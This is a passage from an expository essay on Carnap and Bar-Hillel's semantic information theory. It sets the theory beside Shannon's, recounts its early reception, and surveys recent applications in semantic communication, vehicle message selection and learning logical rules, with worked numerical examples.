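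Carnap and Bar-Hillel also warn that ruling out possibilities can leave us less certain. They say examples are easy to construct but give none. Suppose a mechanic is 90 percent sure that a car has a flat battery, and gives two other faults 5 percent each. The uncertainty is 0.57 bits. A check then shows that the battery is fine. That leaves two equally probable faults, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. The result had a probability of 0.1, so it carries 3.32 bits. A sentence can thus carry a lot of information and still leave us less certain of the answer. In the intelligence test, a middle score carries 1 bit, none of which is about Jones's intelligence.

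The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig was interested in the same difference. In *Some informal information on "information"* (van Dantzig, 1954), a talk about ideas he had first sketched in April 1952, he notes that his theory overlaps with Carnap and Bar-Hillel's. He starts with a story from Bertrand Russell. A tired doctor comes home from a birth, and his wife asks, "Is it a boy or a girl?" He answers, "Yes." She wanted one bit and got none, because she already knew it was one or the other. Similarly, a newspaper may report what hats two prime ministers wore when the reader wants to know whether they reached an agreement.

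Van Dantzig also discusses misleading clues in detective stories. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, as in Agatha Christie's *Cards on the Table*, so identifying the murderer takes 2 bits. A clue raises the probability of an innocent suspect to 85 percent and lowers the others to 5 percent each. The reader's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0.85, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel would count as a gain. But the murderer's probability has fallen from 25 to 5 percent, so learning the truth would now add 4.32 bits instead of 2. Van Dantzig suggests treating such a clue as negative information about the question, which we can do only once we know who the murderer is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's amount of specification requires only the probabilities, so readers can calculate it as they go along, but they cannot tell from it whether a clue has misled them.

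### Squares in place of logarithms

We can average cont in the same way as inf. Before there is any evidence, a hypothesis h on the list has probability m(h) and a cont of 1 − m(h), so

expected cont = the sum of m(h) × (1 − m(h)) = 1 − the sum of m(h)².

With evidence e, we use c(h,e) in place of m(h) and multiply the result by m(e).

Statisticians call this quantity the Gini index, and the philosopher David Ellerman calls it logical entropy. It is the probability that two independent draws from the list give different answers. For Jones's intelligence, ignoring the factor m(e), it is 1 − (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16) = 5/8.

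Ellerman connects the formula with a logic of partitions, which Li describes. A question such as "is a male?" divides the 64 states of the census into two groups of 32. Ellerman collects the ordered pairs of states whose members belong to different groups. There are 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 such pairs out of 64 × 64 = 4,096. That is half, which is also the expected cont of the answer. Expected cont therefore measures the fraction of pairs that an answer would distinguish. Two questions combined distinguish every pair that either one distinguishes, just as a conjunction rules out every state that either of its parts rules out.

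Like expected inf, expected cont is zero when the answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally probable. But expected cont does not behave like Shannon's measure when we use it to judge a test. Carnap and Bar-Hillel state a theorem that the average gain is zero when the test result is inductively independent of the hypotheses. They do not limit the theorem to inf, but it is false for cont.

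To see why, suppose that instead of testing Jones we toss a fair coin. Under inf, the toss gives us no information about Jones's intelligence, as it should. Under cont, learning how the coin landed rules out half the total weight of the possible states, which leaves less for learning Jones's intelligence to rule out. The expected cont falls from 5/8 to 5/16, so the toss seems to give us 5/16 about his intelligence, compared with 13/32 for the actual test. This is because many pairs of states differ in both Jones's intelligence and how the coin landed, so both questions distinguish them. Inf is therefore the better measure for comparing experiments by their relevance to a question.

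### Codes and channels

Engineers care about entropy because Shannon proved theorems about its uses. One of them shows that a code the receiver can read without error must use, on average, at least as many bits per message as the entropy of the source. We can get as close to this limit as we like by encoding long series of messages together.

Suppose a psychologist sends reports about many people, of whom half are average, a quarter bright and a quarter dull. The code "0" for average, "10" for bright and "11" for dull takes an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits per report. This equals the entropy, so no code can have a lower average. If the three kinds are instead equally common, the same code takes 1.67 bits per report, and the entropy is 1.58. The psychologist's expected inf is 1.5 bits in both cases, since it depends on the evidence held beforehand. It predicts the average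 number of bits per report only if the degrees of confirmation match the frequencies.

Another of Shannon's theorems concerns noisy channels. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each signal. At any transmission rate below the capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as we like. Carnap and Bar-Hillel have a counterpart of mutual information, but none of their theorems ties it to a capacity or an error rate, and their theory contains no codes. Shannon's theorem wouldn't carry over to their example of Jones, because it relies on the sender choosing signals that noise is less likely to confuse, and nobody can choose Jones's intelligence to make his score easier to interpret.

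Redundancy is the part of a code that adds length but no information. Its counterpart in the 1952 report is the inefficiency of a vocabulary, such as one in which nearly every weather report is "temperate". Carnap and Bar-Hillel advise against calling this redundancy because the word already has another meaning when applied to concepts. They also adapt the phrase "semantic noise" for cases in which a listener hears every word correctly but gets different information from the sentence than the speaker does. This can happen because the two people take the sentence to belong to different languages or because they have different evidence. The theory distinguishes these two causes of misunderstanding but does not supply a code to prevent either.

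### How information theorists received it

Peter Elias, an information theorist at MIT, reviewed the report in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1954, two years after MacKay had discussed the theory in London. People then disagreed about what "information theory" meant. In Britain, as Anta describes, MacKay and the physicist Dennis Gabor used the phrase for the study of how scientists gain knowledge through measurement. MacKay's broad theory also included the statistician Ronald Fisher's measure of information, and he claimed that meaning belonged in it too.

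Elias and his MIT colleague Robert Fano disliked this project because Shannon had warned against confusing his concept of information with the everyday one. Early in 1953 Fano wrote to Colin Cherry, who organised the London meetings, that "information theory" covered four fields that could not be combined: Shannon's theory, Gabor's analysis of waves, Fisher's statistics and "miscellaneous speculations".

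This is not a judgement on Carnap and Bar-Hillel, whose theory Anta contrasts with MacKay's. In MacKay's theory, meaning depends on what a scientist intends to refer to. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined meaning by the possibilities that a sentence excludes, so it can be calculated without guessing at intentions. Like Fano and Elias, they had also objected to drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that leaves it out.

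Bar-Hillel returned to this objection in a 1955 paper. He described someone who writes "I love you" on a sheet of paper and wants a person 3,000 miles away to know what it says, soon and at low cost. Companies competing for the job hire engineers to find the best combination of accuracy, speed and price, and the engineers can do this without considering what the words mean. Bar-Hillel also observed that British usage had moved the phrase "theory of information" away from communication and towards scientific method, which made it easy to apply a theorem about signals to what a scientist learns. In 1956 Shannon complained that information theory had become "something of a scientific bandwagon".

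### Von Neumann's objection

The entropy formula is older than Shannon's theory. In Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical mechanics, it gives the entropy of a physical system, such as a gas, from the probabilities that the system is in each small region of its possible states. According to a story that Anta repeats, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested the word "entropy" to Shannon because so few scientists understood it.

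Carnap wanted to keep the logical concept apart from the physical one. His papers include a folder from 1952 and 1953 titled *Entropy Notes (Abstract Concept)* (Carnap, 1952). In a private discussion in Princeton in 1952, von Neumann argued against treating concepts of knowledge, such as information, separately from physics. *Why von Neumann rejected Carnap's dualism of information concepts* (Köhler, 2001) reports that the objection baffled Carnap because he had taken the separation for granted. He then withheld a study on information from publication because he feared it did not make some important points clear enough. The report with Bar-Hillel still came out in October 1952, but Carnap's two essays on entropy appeared only in 1977, seven years after his death.

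There is a good reason to separate the two concepts. Adding a word to the language changes the expected inf of an answer, as the different census forms showed, but not the entropy of a gas, which a chemist can determine by measuring heat and temperature. Boltzmann's entropy does still depend on which quantities we use to describe the gas, such as volume and temperature, and a description with more quantities can give a different value. We cannot decide from the formula alone whether to separate the concepts, because it applies to any set of probabilities, whatever they are probabilities of.

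### Is the theory semantic?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel present their theory as semantic, in contrast to Shannon's. But in their languages every atomic sentence carries 1 bit, whatever it means. "a is male" carries 1 bit in the census, as would "a is radioactive" in a language about minerals. We could calculate every score in the census without knowing what "male" and "young" mean. We can also check mechanically whether one sentence entails another, by looking only at how "not", "and" and "or" connect the atomic sentences. A critic might therefore say that the theory is really about syntax, the form of sentences.

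One reply is that the measure gives only the amount of a sentence's content. "a is male" and "b is young" have the same amount of content, but their contents differ because the sentences rule out different states.

Their measure also ignores differences in wording that do not affect the truth of a sentence. Shao and colleagues imagine that Bob tells Ted, "Carol does not like carrots", and Ted tells Alice, "Carol dislikes carrots". The words were not transmitted accurately, but Alice received the right meaning. Similarly, if a sender tosses a coin to choose between two wordings of the same claim, Shannon's measure includes 1 bit for the choice, while inf includes nothing.

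Shannon also had a way to disregard some differences in form. In a little-known paper that Lastras and colleagues discuss, he observed that a sentence and its translation into Morse code can be said to contain the same information, because we can recover each from the other. But his approach covers only reversible changes of code. Carnap and Bar-Hillel treat two sentences as having the same information whenever each entails the other, which depends on the conditions under which they are true.

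The two theories also differ on whether a message must make sense. Anta notes that, with English letter frequencies, "XVXWY" has more Shannon information than "HELLO". Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure applies only to declarative sentences, so it gives neither string a value, but it does give one to "the sender transmitted XVXWY". If a language treats all five-letter strings as equally probable, this sentence and "the sender transmitted HELLO" each carry 23.5 bits.

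These replies show that the theory depends on truth and not just on strings of symbols, but they don't show that it depends on what "male" means. Showing that requires Carnap's meaning postulates, which the 1952 report mentions only in a footnote. With the postulate "all fathers are male", and equal probabilities for fathers, other males and females, "a is a father" carries 1.58 bits and "a is male" carries 0.58. Both sentences are atomic, but they no longer have the same score because of what the words mean.

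Schroeder (2024), in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information*, calls it a "myth" that we can separate the syntactic and semantic aspects of language at all. The example of fathers gives this some support, since the postulate is itself a sentence that we can apply mechanically once it is written down. But somebody who knows the language has to write it, because we can't infer it from the form of the words "father" and "male".

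Even then, only the relations between meanings affect the score. If we replace "father" with "square" and "male" with "rectangular", the postulate becomes "all squares are rectangular", and every number stays the same. The calculation never uses the rules of the language that specify that one word refers to fathers and the other to squares.

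## What has the measure been used for?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel hoped that their theory would help people design experiments and tests. Like Jones's intelligence test, these could be compared by the average number of bits of information they provide.

The comparison depends on the question. Suppose an employer could also buy a test that is never wrong but shows only whether a person is dull.

| Question | Average gain from Jones's test, in bits | Average gain from the test for dullness, in bits |
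|---|---|---|
| Is Jones bright, average or dull? | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Is Jones bright? | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The test for dullness is much better for sorting people into three groups, but an employer who only wants to find bright people learns slightly more from Jones's test.

Statisticians came to judge experiments by their expected information, but they got the idea from Shannon. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity on average. His measure has the same form as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's amount of specification, but its probabilities describe what the experimenter believes beforehand. Many computerised tests also choose each question by how much the answer should reveal about the person, usually with Ronald Fisher's measure of information. Logical probabilities were of little use for these purposes because experimenters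 measure doses and temperatures, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel's 1952 languages cannot express, and usually have earlier data to supply the probabilities. A tester needs probabilities only for the hypotheses and results being compared, nine in Jones's test, so the number of states is not an obstacle.

### Weights taken from a source

Communication engineers made more use of the theory itself, almost sixty years later. In *Towards a Theory of Semantic Communication* (2011), Bao, Basu and colleagues kept the range of a sentence and the formula for inf, but weighted each state by the statistical probability that a source will observe it.

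They compare "Rex is not a tyrannosaurus" with "Rex is not a dog". If both properties are basic, each sentence carries 1 bit in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's scheme. If instead 40 percent of the animals people talk about are dogs and one in a thousand is a tyrannosaurus, and the sentences are weighted accordingly, "Rex is not a dog" carries 0.74 bits and "Rex is not a tyrannosaurus" only 0.0014. An engineer can estimate these frequencies by counting and does not have to choose a value for λ. But the amount of information in a sentence then depends on facts about the world and changes when they do.

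Carnap and Bar-Hillel allowed states to have unequal weights and defined how much information a sentence adds to existing evidence, so Bao and colleagues are not quite right to describe the older theory as one that counts states and has no background knowledge. They add a way to use background knowledge to shorten messages. For example, it takes 2 bits to say which of four equally probable combinations of sex and age describes a person. If sender and receiver both know that every male is young, only three combinations remain and 1.585 bits are enough, a saving of 21 percent.

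They also relate the entropy of the messages to the entropy of the states:

entropy of messages = entropy of states + redundancy − ambiguity.

Redundancy is the uncertainty about the message that remains when we know the state, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about the state that remains when we know the message. The entropy of the messages is the entropy of the states plus the redundancy minus the ambiguity. Suppose there are four equally probable kinds of person. If a sender reports only the person's sex, the message entropy is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit. If the sender reports the exact kind but tosses a coin to choose between two wordings, it is 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 bits. If only the meaning matters, the sender can always use the same wording and save the extra bit.

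Their counterpart of Shannon's theorem on noisy channels is less convincing, and they only sketch its proof. The theorem gives a "semantic capacity" that can exceed the channel's ordinary capacity, but an error is counted only when the receiver ends up with a false message. A message that noise has turned into a tautology would not count as an error, so a high semantic capacity does not guarantee that the receiver learns what the sender meant.

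In Bao and colleagues' work, the number of states still grows as 2ⁿ for n atomic sentences. They built a calculator for sentences without quantifiers, and conceded that codes that reach their limits might be hard to compute. For languages with quantifiers, they suggested giving more weight to states with short descriptions, but no program can find the shortest description in every case. They also noticed that, because contradictions have an infinite score, adding one sentence that contradicts the rest makes a large database as informative as possible by this measure. A collection as large as the Web almost certainly contains contradictions.

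### Helping a receiver who can reason

Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask in *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit* how many bits a sender needs if the receiver can draw conclusions. Alice, the sender, knows a sentence s. Bob, the receiver, knows a weaker sentence r, which s entails. Alice wants Bob to be able to prove a sentence q, which also follows from s. For example, Bob can prove "my pet is not a cow" from "cows eat grass and my pet does not eat grass".

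Their longer paper contains a small code that shows where the savings come from. Suppose a key is in one of six rooms. Alice knows that it is in room 4, and that somebody will ask Bob to prove that it is not in room 1. Bob does not know yet which room the question will be about. Alice could name the right room or the room to exclude, and either would take log 6, or 2.58 bits. But she and Bob can agree beforehand on four lists:

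- rooms 1, 2 and 3
- rooms 1, 4 and 5
- rooms 2, 4 and 6
- rooms 3, 5 and 6

For any two rooms, some list contains one but not the other. Alice tells Bob that the key is in one of the rooms on the list 2, 4 and 6, which takes only 2 bits because there are four lists. Bob can rule out room 1, and also rooms 3 and 5. Lastras and colleagues call this "less is more" because the message is shorter than either of the obvious ones, yet lets Bob prove more than he needs to.

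In general, Alice can sort the states that Bob still considers possible into three groups. He must keep every state in which s is true, so that he never believes anything that conflicts with what Alice knows. He must rule out every state in which q is false. The remaining states do not matter, and this freedom is what shortens the message. Let a be the average share of all states that Bob must keep, and b the average share that he must rule out. The cost function is

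Λ(a,b) = a × log((a + b)/a) + b × log((a + b)/b).

Λ(a,b) is the number of bits per state, so the whole message takes Λ(a,b) times the number of states. Lastras and colleagues proved that some method always achieves this length, apart from an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also proved that no method uses fewer bits on average if each state falls into its group independently of the others, with the same probabilities for every state.

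A language with ten atomic sentences has 1,024 states. If, on average, s is true in 128 of them, q in 384 and r in 512, Bob must keep 128 states and rule out 512 − 384 = 128. Each group is 1/8 of the states, so Λ is 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 = 1/4, and the message takes 256 bits.

| What Alice conveys | States Bob must keep | States Bob must rule out | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for Bob to prove q | 128 | 128 | 256 |
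| Exactly q | 384 | 128 | 415 |
| Exactly s | 128 | 384 | 415 |
| Exactly s, if Bob knows nothing | 128 | 896 | 557 |

One of their practical codes uses a table of random zeros and ones that Alice and Bob share, with a column for each state. Alice looks for a set of rows that add up, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, to a 1 in every column Bob must keep and a 0 in every column he must rule out. She then sends the number of rows she considered and, for each row, a bit showing whether it belongs to the set. This takes about one row for every state that matters. In the example, that is 256 bits plus an overhead of about 17, which is close to the limit. The code is less efficient when the two groups of states differ in size.

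If Alice wants Bob to be able to prove everything she can, the limit is the same whether or not she knows r. They agree beforehand on how to sort all possible ranges into numbered bins. Alice sends the number of the bin that holds the range of s, and Bob picks the one range in that bin that fits what he knows. They may first need a few short messages to agree on the bin size.

The theory also gives the number of bits a correction takes, which inf could not do. Suppose Bob's sentence contradicts Alice's and he is willing to give it up. If his sentence is true in 256 states and hers in 128 others, Alice has to pick out her 128 from the 768 he had ruled out, which takes 499 bits. If her sentence had entailed his, she would have needed 256 bits. The ratio of the first number to the second grows without limit as Bob's sentence becomes more specific. Lastras and colleagues call the model an "unrealistic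 cartoon" of misinformation, and people do not usually give up a belief so readily.

### Against ordinary compression

To test their codes, Lastras and colleagues generated sentences with ten atomic sentences each, 1,000 cases for every setting. They compared their codes with three standard text compression programs, gzip, lzma and bzip2. To help the text compressors, they first rewrote each sentence in a compact form and let the programs compress all 1,000 cases together, while their own codes handled one case at a time. They still report savings "in integer multiples", in a field where advances are often a few percent. Their codes did not reach the theoretical limit at every setting.

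However, they produced each range by deciding at random, state by state, whether it belonged. The limit is exact under these conditions, but the sentences people use don't have random ranges. For example, "a is male" is nine characters long and is true in 512 of the 1,024 states. A code that sends the size of its range and then the range's place in a list of all ranges of that size needs more than 1,000 bits. If Alice and Bob know which sentences are likely, they can give those sentences short codes, and another of the paper's theorems covers this case. But Λ depends only on the average sizes of the ranges.

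The number of bits needed per state is also a serious limitation. At a quarter of a bit per state, a language with 20 atomic sentences needs 262,144 bits, and one with 40 needs about 275 billion. The theory still uses ranges, including to check entailment, but it replaces logical probability with the probability that Alice knows a sentence with a certain range, which someone has to determine.

### What should a car report?

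The content measure has also been used to choose which observations cars share with each other. In Saz, Xiong and Fekri's *On The Theory of Semantic Information and Communication for Logical Inference*, a central assistant receives the observations of all the road users but can broadcast only a few, so it picks those with the highest cont. Saz, Xiong and Fekri compared it with an assistant that picks observations at random. They ran the test in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with 18 cars and pedestrians and 13 traffic rules written in logic.

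| Observations broadcast | Rules fully observed, cont / random | Rules not observed at all, cont / random | Informativeness about the true state, cont / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% / 23.9% | 26.3% / 31.7% | 38.2% / 35.7% |
| 3 | 50.9% / 36.9% | 26.2% / 20.2% | 50.4% / 41.5% |
| 7 | 61.7% / 62.7% | 19.1% / 7.3% | 71.0% / 53.1% |
| 10 | 65.7% / 78.4% | 14.1% / 2.9% | 81.4% / 62.5% |

Selecting observations by cont always gives a more informative picture of the city than selecting them at random. But for applying the traffic rules, random selection is better from seven observations on. In Saz and colleagues' own figures, its lead in fully observed rules grows from 1 percentage point to almost 13, although they write that this advantage diminishes. One would expect this result from a measure that rewards irrelevant additions, because an observation can rule out many states without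 ruling out any that matter to a driver.

They keep the calculation manageable by building a smaller language for each set of observations, with only the individuals and relations that the observations mention. But the scores then depend on the vocabulary, so a new observation can change them just by adding a new word.

Saz and Fekri (2026) select messages according to what the receiver has to decide. Each traffic rule has a condition, such as "a pedestrian is in the intersection", and the condition's uncertainty is its probability times its cont given the evidence. If we leave out the weight of the evidence, cont is one minus the probability, so a condition with a probability of 0.5 counts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.1 counts 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The best message is the one that reduces the total uncertainty most. If the probability is 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for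 an ambulance, a message that settles whether there is a pedestrian would therefore take priority over one that settles whether there is an ambulance. The formula does not account for which mistake would be worse.

They tested this in LogiCity with 20 cars, 8 pedestrians and four rule sets ranging from 12 to 48 rules. In the most favourable setting, which used roadside sensors, a car that received no messages chose the same action as a fully informed car in 86.9 percent of steps. One selected message raised this to 98.4 percent and three raised it to 100 percent, while five random messages raised it only to 95.2 percent. The gains were smaller when the information came from other cars, because their combined observations missed some relevant information.

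Here the states are Hintikka's constituents, all equally probable, and there are so many that the formula involves whole numbers with billions of digits. Instead of calculating them, the program ranks the possible selections by a few small numbers that give the same order, starting with how many rule conditions the messages fail to prove. A programmer might well have chosen that criterion without any theory of information, so we can learn little about logical probability from the good results.

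In a paper on autonomous driving, Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026) moved to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, and used 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook. Each car sent facts to a roadside unit, which combined them, drew conclusions and sent some of these back. A language model in each car then chose an action. Each car and the roadside unit could send up to 25 facts at a time, or 40 in one of the ten scenarios.

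| Average over ten scenarios | Selection by content | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant facts kept, car to roadside | 92.7% | 44.5% |
| Safety-relevant facts kept, roadside to car | 97.1% | 56.3% |
| Driving score, out of 100 | 93.8 | 46.0 |
| Collisions, total | 0 | 22 |

The paper's introduction gives 16 collisions for random selection, but the figures for the separate scenarios add up to 22.

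The probabilities come from Carnap's continuum, and a second layer, inspired by Hintikka, covers which kinds of situation can occur. Adding up all the combinations would take too long, so the program replaces the unknown number of possible kinds with its average. Saz and colleagues also drop the factor m(e) from the 1952 formula for what h adds to e. This leaves 1 − c(h,e), so an expected result can no longer add more content than a surprising one.

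A comparison with random selection shows that the choice of facts matters and that this method finds relevant ones. In the crashes, the cars acted sensibly on the information they had but lacked a crucial fact. The comparison does not show that finding that fact requires cont or logical probability. A car could report whatever is closest to another car's path, or any fact that a traffic rule mentions, and neither paper tests such a simple method. Each method was also run only once on each CARLA scenario, and the cars worked from accurate descriptions of what was in view, which real cameras do not always provide.

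### Counting meanings

Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, count how many hypotheses with different consequences can be formed from a set of possible rules. A program that learns rules usually starts from a list of candidate rules, called a template, and any selection from the list is a hypothesis. N candidates give 2ᴺ selections, but many have exactly the same consequences.

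One example is a network of 15 Florentine families connected by 20 marriages. The Medici start with a mark, and each candidate rule passes the mark from one family to another that it has married into. Each marriage gives two rules, one in each direction, so there are 40 rules and about 1.1 trillion ways to select from them. These selections produce only 4,104 different sets of marked families, so specifying what a selection means takes about 12 bits, rather than the 40 needed to specify the selection itself.

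The number also limits how many mistakes a learner has to make. Suppose the learner guesses whether each family has the mark by taking a majority vote of the meanings that are still possible. Every mistake rules out at least half of those meanings, so the learner can make at most 12 mistakes. In 300 runs, the learner made 5.3 mistakes on average and never more than 10.

Tiwari and colleagues call their count a "concrete, computable realization" of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's intuition. They keep the principle that hypotheses with the same consequences have the same content. If all 4,104 meanings are equally probable, each has an inf of 12 bits. One could instead treat all selections of rules as equally probable, so that a meaning is more probable if more selections lead to it. The inf of a meaning then ranges from 6 to 20 bits and averages 14.35. Choosing between these weightings is much like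 choosing between equal weights for structures and equal weights for states. Neither is always better, since equal weights for selections do well when the true rules are a random selection.

Their method does not have to list the meanings when the candidate rules form a simple enough pattern. For a family tree of 366 kinds of carnivore, with about 10⁹¹ meanings, the program adds up the weights branch by branch and calculates that specifying one meaning takes 302 bits.

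They also tested the learner on unreliable data. When 5 percent or more of the answers were wrong, a learner that discarded every meaning that conflicted with an answer discarded the true one in every run, and its final error rate was 43 to 47 percent, little better than guessing. A learner that only lowered the weight of such meanings had an error rate of 0.4 percent on the Florentine families with 10 percent of the answers wrong. Evidence in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory also rules out states permanently, so someone who applies the theory to fallible reports should take "the sensor reported a pedestrian" as the evidence, not "there is a pedestrian".
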